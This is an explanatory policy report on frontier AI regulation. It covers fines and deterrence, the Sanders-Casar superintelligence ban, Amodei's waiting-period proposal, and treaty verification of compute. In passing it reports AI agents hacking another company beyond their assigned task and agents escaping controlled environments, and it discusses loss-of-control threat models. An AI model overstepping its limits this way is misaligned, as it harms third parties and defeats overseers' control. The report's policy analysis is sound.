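Trump chose a voluntary scheme instead. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Unlike the state laws, the order includes a capability threshold that the government sets and measures itself. But the threshold covers only hacking, the public can't see the tests, and developers whose models cross the threshold are only invited to give access.

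The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so agencies can't use that section as the basis for a licence. Congress could still create one, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later the government used one of those powers to impose a compulsory restriction. CSIS reports that an export control directive of 12 June blocked access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who aren't US citizens.

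The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on them. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws he considers onerous. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state laws.

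Pillsbury also reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. That case isn't about frontier models, so a win for xAI wouldn't by itself undo SB 53, though it could encourage similar lawsuits. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. In case federal rules replace its own, Illinois's act lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, including on audits.

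### The deterrence sum

If a developer cared only about money, a penalty would deter it when

pF > G

Here F is the penalty, p is the probability of having to pay it, and G is what the developer gains from the breach.

Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. That is about $178 million a day, or $124,000 a minute. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to bring in the amount of each penalty.

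| Penalty | Amount | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, one day without a disclosure statement | $1,000 | Half a second |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, a repeat violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.95 billion | 11 days |
| EU, 7% of turnover | $4.55 billion | 26 days |

The European figures are too high for a fast-growing company, because the EU calculates the percentage from the previous financial year's turnover. If a developer took in $10 billion last year and now earns revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, a 3% fine is at most $300 million, which is less than two days of current revenue.

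Suppose a developer can release a model six weeks early by skipping required tests, and that the early release raises its revenue by 5% during those weeks. If its revenue is normally $65 billion a year, it gains $375 million, ignoring costs. Even if California were certain to collect its $1 million penalty, that would be less than 0.3% of the gain. The attorney general would have to prove 375 separate violations to offset the full gain.

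A fine of $1.95 billion would deter the same breach if the developer expected more than a 19% chance of having to pay it. That probability might be hard to achieve. If regulators discover 30% of such breaches, pursue half of those and win half the cases they pursue, the chance of a fine is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The expected fine is then about $146 million, well below the gain. At that probability, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the breach.

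A small penalty can still deter a breach that saves the developer little. If a developer saves $50,000 by not publishing a transparency report, a $1 million penalty is enough as long as the chance of paying it is above 5%. A missing report is easy to notice. California's penalty suits the duty to publish much better than the duty to comply, because complying might one day mean halting a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

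The calculation leaves out several deterrents. A lawsuit could reveal embarrassing documents, scare off business customers and worry investors. People harmed by a model may be able to sue for far more than $1 million under ordinary law. Managers may also obey simply because it is the law, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that companies don't always maximise short-term revenue. These deterrents are stronger for a company with a reputation to protect than for one that is desperate to catch up.

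Raising the fines under the state laws could weaken the limits developers set for themselves. A developer that faced a $5 billion penalty for breaking its own framework would have its lawyers remove every promise it might not want to keep. Larger penalties would work better if legislators or a regulator set at least some of the limits, so that a company couldn't reduce its risk by promising less.

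### Why an order to stop can weigh more

A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but an order to withdraw a model is harder to budget for because the losses grow every day and the company doesn't know in advance how long the order will last. Suppose a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue earns a quarter of it in the EU from one model. Withdrawing the model would cost about $45 million a day in sales, so after 44 days the loss would exceed a 3% fine. The developer might also permanently lose customers who switched to a competitor.

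An order to withdraw a model also addresses the danger directly, because it keeps the model off the market until the regulator is satisfied, whereas a company that pays a fine can go on selling it. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages.

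Regulators have good reasons to be reluctant to order a model's withdrawal, however. By the time they act, hospitals and software companies may depend on the model, so withdrawing it would harm many people who did nothing wrong. Developers know this and may doubt that a regulator would withdraw a popular model. A threat to delay a launch is more believable, because nobody relies on a model that hasn't come out. Withdrawal also can't retrieve weights that a developer has published, and a European order wouldn't stop the developer from using the model at its offices in San Francisco.

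The penalty clauses in the California and Illinois laws provide only for fines. California's older unfair competition law allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and the attorney general might try to use it against a developer that ignored its framework. But a judge could at most order the developer to do what it had promised, so a vague framework would weaken the order as much as it weakens the fine.

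### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit against a frontier developer under SB 53 appears to have become public, nor any fine or withdrawal under the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. This isn't very surprising, because SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four. New York's act doesn't apply until January. Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers are complying, regulators are negotiating with them privately, or breaches have gone unnoticed.

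The Hugging Face break-in shows how little the laws cover even a serious incident. OpenAI's agents hacked another company, but that isn't in itself a violation of SB 53. The attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework, made a misleading statement or failed to file a required report. Federal hacking law forbids the act directly, and Trump's June order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases involving AI. But the hacking law generally requires intentional or knowing access, which is hard to prove against a company whose agents broke in without instructions.

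From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on safety incidents. The reports will contain only anonymised totals, so readers may learn how many incidents the office reviewed but not which developers were responsible.

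## Proposed laws to ban, pause or slow the most advanced AI

No American or European law in force clearly allows an official to stop a developer from training a model. Two proposals from autumn 2026 would change that. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI above a certain level of general ability and halt most frontier development until a new department wrote safety rules. Amodei's outline for a law, published on 30 November, would let development continue, but the government could block a training run, and developers would have to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

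### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors announced their bill on 3 September, before releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defined artificial superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covered any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level.

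They used narrower wording when they introduced the bill on 23 September. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the bill covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill's definition in nearly the same terms, so the narrower version seems to be the one before Congress.

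Neither wording specifies which humans to compare the AI with, and that choice matters as much as the change from "match" to "exceed". The table gives a rough judgement of what each wording would cover in December 2026.

| Wording | Compared with an ordinary adult | Compared with a specialist in each field |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Current frontier models and probably several older chatbots | Possibly the strongest current models |
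| Exceeds people across most domains | Arguably the strongest current models | Probably none yet |

The early wording could have banned products that millions of people already use. Chatbots translate, write code and answer exam questions at least as well as most adults. Amodei writes that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", a statement a prosecutor could cite as evidence.

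Under the later wording, a case would depend on the list of domains. Suppose a court accepts a list of 20 academic and professional subjects, and a model beats people in 12 of them. The model is illegal because it exceeds people in most domains. If the defence then persuades the court to add ten more, such as running a business for a year or calming an angry customer, and the model fails at all ten, the same model leads in only 12 of 30 domains and is legal.

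Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, no matter how it performs in other fields. The September summary included systems able to do this by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", while the later release mentions only overthrowing it. The narrower wording is better, because "undermining" might have covered a model that was just very good at writing propaganda. But nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer it from tests of hacking, persuasion and long-term planning.

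According to The Standard, the bill would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence. Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and he said in the press release that it would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". These restrictions could affect existing models sooner than the ban itself. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic could argue that Claude isn't replacing humans because people still decide what it works on, but that argument will get weaker as people do less of the work.

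### The pause, the department and the penalties

The ban has no numerical threshold, but the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, the same figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. That almost certainly includes every current frontier model. The secretary in charge of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already public. People could keep using existing chatbots, but the ban on modifying them could make them harder to secure. If attackers found a new jailbreak, the developer would normally train the model further to resist it. Unless the final law exempted safety fixes, the developer would have to rely on a separate filter or take the model offline.

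The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules, which could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after its founding law was signed in November 2002, but it mostly took over existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulates, which pay far more. Senators who wanted a longer pause could also refuse to confirm the department's leaders.

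After the pause, developers would need permission both to develop advanced models and to deploy them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, including training. The bill would therefore provide the authority that OpenAI's proposal for perplexity limits lacks, with power over unreleased models.

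Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting without a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking the law. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. An executive who read a warning that the next model might exceed the law's limit and trained it anyway could be guilty without wanting to build superintelligence.

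In their own summary, the sponsors compare the sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* attributes the comparison to press coverage.

Because the law threatens prison, its vague definition is a bigger problem than it would be if the only penalty were a fine. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and any defendant with a good lawyer would ask them to. The department could help by publishing tests and the scores it would treat as superhuman. Developers would then know what the law forbids, but they could also train their models to score just below the threshold.

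Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. In the deterrence calculation for fines, F would become the value of the whole company, so even a 1% chance of losing it could outweigh the gain from an early release. But prosecutors might hesitate to use the penalty, because thousands of employees and customers would suffer for a few executives' decision.

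Dissolving a company also doesn't destroy its models. A liquidator normally sells a failed company's assets to pay its debts, and the most valuable asset would be the forbidden weights. The bill would therefore let the government seize intellectual property connected with a violation, and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If somebody has already built an AI that nobody can control, the government may be unable to seize it and a trial would be of little use, so the permits and inspections matter more than the prison terms.

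### Amodei's five principles

Amodei accepts much of the sponsors' account of the danger but rejects a pause. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his two reasons, that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with bad aims could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

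In September, he mostly asked companies to coordinate voluntarily, because legislation takes time. But he acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The obvious difficulty is antitrust law, since rivals who agree to slow down together may look like a cartel. His November outline deals with this by making the slowdown a legal duty. It has five principles:

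1. Developers assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators check whether each company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
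4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle would turn the companies' if-then commitments into law. An official, not the developer, would decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and the developer couldn't lower the standard because a rival had done so.

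It would also require officials to judge things that nobody can yet measure well. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports a power to block models but thinks the state of the science makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than safety, though companies would have a reason to relabel research as customer service or safety work.

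The risk assessments that a company writes for the government may not be the ones it relies on. Thezvi points out that Anthropic has one document to comply with California's SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, and that OpenAI also has two frameworks. He thinks a developer will, if necessary, make "one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real'". Evaluators embedded in a company could compare its reports with what staff do, but thezvi says companies haven't given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

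Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants to keep ordinary liability, so that a company that complied with the new law but failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm it caused. That would be valuable, because a company sued over a cyberattack could otherwise produce its certificate and argue in its defence that the government had approved the model.

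### How much a waiting period would slow development

Amodei's wait is easier to analyse than his other four principles because it comes with a number. If a developer needs c days to build a new generation of models and then has to wait w days before using it to build the next, the number of generations per year is

g = 365 / (c + w)

A developer with a four-month cycle (about 122 days) produces three generations a year. Adding 90 days makes the cycle 212 days and reduces the number of generations to about 1.7 a year.

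| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Two months | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| One month | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| One week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

However fast development becomes, the number of AI generations a year (g) can't exceed 365/w, where w is the wait in days. The limit is about four with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself. The wait therefore has a modest effect now, but a very large one if AI starts to build its successors in days. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

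There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A 90-day wait would make a four-month cycle about 1.7 times as long, which in theory would offset most of that acceleration.

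Developers can do some of the work on the next generation during the wait, although the formula assumes they can't. While the new model sits idle, people and older models can collect data, try out designs and fix the training software. If two of the four months' work can happen during the wait, the cycle grows from 122 days to only 151, and the developer still produces 2.4 generations a year. If the developer can fill the whole wait with useful work, the schedule hardly changes, except that the work goes more slowly without the best model.

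The formula also counts generations without measuring how much each one improves on the last. A developer allowed only four a year might combine more improvements into each generation, which would give evaluators more to examine at once. Or it might release small updates and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the one before. To account for the cumulative effect of small updates, the law would have to require comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

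Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait would achieve little. If humanity is six model generations away from losing control of AI, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that loss by 84 days, less than three months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which is much harder to dismiss.

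But that's an upper bound for six generations, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Lifland's model predicts far less delay. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, the model's median estimate is that AI research would be fully automated about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland warns that these are medians of wide distributions, and nobody has been able to check such a model against an actual intelligence explosion. Still, the gap between 12 months and two suggests that the delay depends more on how much progress continues during the waits than on whether the law requires 60 days or 90.

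Amodei can reply that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor and gives people time to study it. His proposal would also let an agency extend the wait if people needed longer. To use that power well, the agency would need clear conditions for ending the wait, such as completed tests or an explanation of strange behaviour. Otherwise, it might be unable to justify the delay when the developer asked every 90 days why it still couldn't use its own model.

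Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. Competition explains Anthropic's choice but may not excuse it. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that waited 90 days each time could fall behind quickly, which is a strong argument for making the wait compulsory.

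### Rivals in China

Critics of both proposals warn that American developers would slow down while Chinese developers carried on. Amodei himself says the leading American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a 12-month lead. If Lifland's estimates are right, a six-month lead would last until AI research was fully automated, but little might be left by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work.

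The same figures create a problem for Amodei's September argument that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown of that length is longer than American developers' lead, so they would lose it before gaining the time he wants, unless China slowed down too or the lead grew.

Amodei proposes to hold China back by other means. He supports restrictions on advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, better protection against theft of models, and measures to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers. Thezvi reports that Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. Export controls might extend a nine-month lead to 18 months, but they also give China's leaders a reason to distrust an American offer to slow down together.

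Sanders puts more weight on negotiation. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, he recalled that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would make it official American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls as one tool. But Reagan didn't stop building missiles before he had a treaty, while the bill would start its pause in the United States without waiting for China.

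Lifland's reason for pausing first is that it would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American developers could resume, as slowly as possible. A pause that could end this way would be less risky than one that could end only when a new department was ready. But someone would have to decide that the talks had failed, and companies that wanted to resume would press for that decision from the first week.

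How much of its lead the United States should give up to slow AI development depends on how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that reducing the risks this far will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Thezvi thinks the United States has a larger effective lead than Amodei suggests, and sees no good explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely at all.

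### Who would control the regulator

Both proposals would give officials great power over a few companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei explains at length how to make AI behave well, but not how to ensure that the officials who could shut it down do too, Freedom Bunker reports. This is a little unfair, because Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and American companies can usually challenge an agency's decision in court. But a court case can take longer than a generation of models, so a developer might lose its position in the market even if it wins the case.

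A president with the power to block training could use it against a company that refused a military contract, or could approve a friend's model too easily. This worry is real for Anthropic, because the government's export control directive in June targeted its models. Lifland accepts that there are "many huge problems" with giving the government this power, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

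The Sanders-Casar bill would let a secretary adjust the compute threshold every year, and Trump would nominate the first secretary if the bill became law before January 2029. Annual adjustments could keep the law up to date as training methods improve, but they could also make it meaningless. At a threshold of 10³⁰ operations, for example, the rules for advanced AI would cover no existing model. Congress could prevent this by letting the secretary lower the threshold but requiring a vote to raise it.

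Le Pogam also fears regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should control. He argues that rules designed for companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so a video start-up wouldn't need a team of compliance lawyers. A company trying to join the leaders would need one, and paying $20 million for audits would hurt it much more than it would hurt Anthropic.

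The waiting period probably does less to protect the leaders. A company just behind the frontier could use its models immediately while the leaders waited, which would help it catch up. Lobbyists would have more to gain from influencing the details, such as which research counts as safety work or who gets a licence to test models. Legislators could reduce that influence by setting those rules in public and barring testers from taking jobs at companies they recently assessed.

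### Other bills and the next Congress

Other federal bills take different routes:

- Sanders introduced U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026) in March to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would limit the supply of computing power for everyone, including hospitals and weather forecasters, and wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model in a data centre it already had.
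- The AI Risk Evaluation Act concerns the testing of advanced systems. Its text on congress.wiki treats a system as deployed only when the developer gives access to someone outside its custody. A duty that began at deployment would therefore miss internal use.
- A draft of the Great American AI Act defines "independent verification organization" and acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. That language belongs to managed risk, not to an absolute ban.

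The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Sanders and Casar had said that their bill should be a top priority if that happened, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who supports it, has called for a pause and a ban on "day 1". But both versions are still in committee and will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

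Even then, the bill is very unlikely to become law soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Many Democrats may prefer something milder, since Sanders and Casar come from the party's progressive wing.

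The election results are weak evidence of public support for a ban. Landes reports that voters approved about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres. Most of these measures came from concerns about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and voters who share those concerns may have no opinion about recursive self-improvement.

Parts of Amodei's outline have a better chance of passing. Trump endorsed outside auditors and internal controls in the White House Accord. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments. A law on audits and incident reports could plausibly attract enough Republicans. The power to block a training run is much closer to the compulsory licensing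 that the administration has rejected, so negotiators would probably drop it first.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was already worried in June about how slowly politics moves. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If Congress takes two years to pass a law, a developer on a four-month cycle will have trained six generations of models before the first 90-day wait begins.

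## How countries could agree on limits and check each other

A country that limits its own AI developers still has to worry about developers in other countries. Amodei's waiting period and the Sanders-Casar pause both face this objection. An international agreement could answer it, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same.

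### Why restraint depends on checking

The table gives invented scores for two countries that must each decide whether to hold back or race. Higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A scores 4, B scores 4 | A scores 0, B scores 3 |
| **A races** | A scores 3, B scores 0 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

A country would gain less from winning an AI race than from mutual restraint, because it might be unable to control what it builds, and losing control would hurt the winner as much as the loser. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the United States could lose a race with China, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of AI altogether.

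Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. A's expected score is 4p if it holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, if it races. Holding back is better only if

4p > p + 2

which requires p to be above two-thirds. A may therefore race even though both countries would be happier if neither did.

Now suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching B early enough for A to start racing again. If B cheats, A's expected score is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, instead of 0. Holding back is now better if

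4p + 1.8(1 − p) > p + 2

so p needs to be only about 17%. A can hold back while strongly suspecting that B will cheat.

Some governments may believe they could win an AI race safely. If such a government scores racing alone at 5 and mutual restraint at 4, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. Trust alone won't change that, but inspections can. If cheating scores 5 when undetected and 2 when the other side finds out and resumes racing, complying is the better choice once the chance of detection is above one in three.

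Both calculations assume that detection comes in time. If a secret project takes six months and inspectors need eight to find it, they will be too late to stop it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Washington may be underestimating p, and an American sprint could provoke the race it fears.

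### A treaty written out in full

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted it article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call its numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

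| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved methods, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that the EU uses as its threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better training methods could reduce that amount.

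They also avoid much of the trouble that the Sanders-Casar bill has with its definition. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors wouldn't have to show that a model fits that definition, because the treaty would presume that any unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence.

Countries would keep track of chips as well as training. Within 120 days, each member would have to find and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and move it into a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Members would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, which is easier because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes around 90%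 of the most advanced logic chips.

An Executive Council would run the treaty. At first, its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would keep the register and could change the thresholds for 30 days in an emergency. If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

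The veto undermines this part of the design because it would make the two countries most able to build superintelligence the hardest to inspect at short notice. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in Nevada. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious.

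Members would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could act to disrupt the project. The draft would gather chips into known places partly so that other countries could disable them if a member persisted. A small country might take that threat seriously, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to help prevent.

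The draft's most controversial article restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, and inspectors would have to look for clusters 27 times smaller. The draft would therefore ban research that greatly reduces the compute needed to train general-purpose AI or that lets people train it across scattered sites. Members would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. By the draft's estimate, the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff in total, so monitoring them may be feasible, though they would strongly object.

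### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make an illegal training run impractically slow. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time needed to reach the ban is

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. Scher and colleagues give two years. Both figures are correct, but they describe different ways of running the chip. The five-year figure assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% of the chip's peak speed. The two-year figure assumes 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and 50% of the peak. A determined cheat would choose the faster way, so two years is the safer number for a treaty.

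The same cheat could also use several clusters. At the faster rate, 64 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months. They would cost about $2 million and could be split into four clusters of 16, each small enough to escape registration. Slow connections between the clusters would waste some of their computing power. The draft forbids linking them, but to enforce that, inspectors would have to notice four rooms of ordinary-looking equipment.

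Frontier-sized runs are much easier to find. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in six months would take between 6,400 and 16,000 H100s, depending on the same assumptions. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s. Countries could therefore enforce a treaty on today's largest training runs fairly well, but enforcement would become less reliable as smaller runs became dangerous. This makes the research ban important to the whole design, even though it is the part countries are least likely to accept.

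### Milder designs

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI development above an agreed amount of compute, and tested emergency plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes oversight above the threshold instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. More governments might sign that, because they would give up less. But the institutes would need to agree on which risks are unacceptable, whereas Scher's inspectors would mostly have to count computing operations.

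Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings make legal work between countries urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check. How far this is possible today depends on the method.

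### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent layers of verification. Any one of them could in principle expose a violation, so a country would have to evade all six to cheat undetected.

| Layer | How it would work | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but they aren't secure enough against a hostile government |
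| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | No |
| Power meters and other sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes |
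| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal hidden projects | Yes |

The three methods that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. A secret project with 50 loyal engineers may never produce a whistleblower. The technical methods could eventually have much smaller margins of error, and Baker and colleagues outline plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified. For now, they expect that a government could get around these methods.

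Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly conclude that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. Engineers could probably design and test one promising exception, a secure processor attached to an existing chip, in under two years. Physical inspections could begin at once, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that no one removes any chips.

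Inspectors who know where the chips are also need a way to check what they are doing. One way is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator declares every job and shows that the remaining chip time is too little for an illegal run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its records account for 97% of their time over 90 days. The missing 3% comes to 648,000 chip-hours, enough for 9.3 × 10²³ operations, which is close to the amount at which Scher's ban begins. A data centre ten times larger would have to account for 99.7% of its chip time to give the same assurance.

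Inspectors could test the records by repeating random pieces of the declared work. If 1% of the pieces were false, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But the inspectors would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the developer's code, and building one is a research problem.

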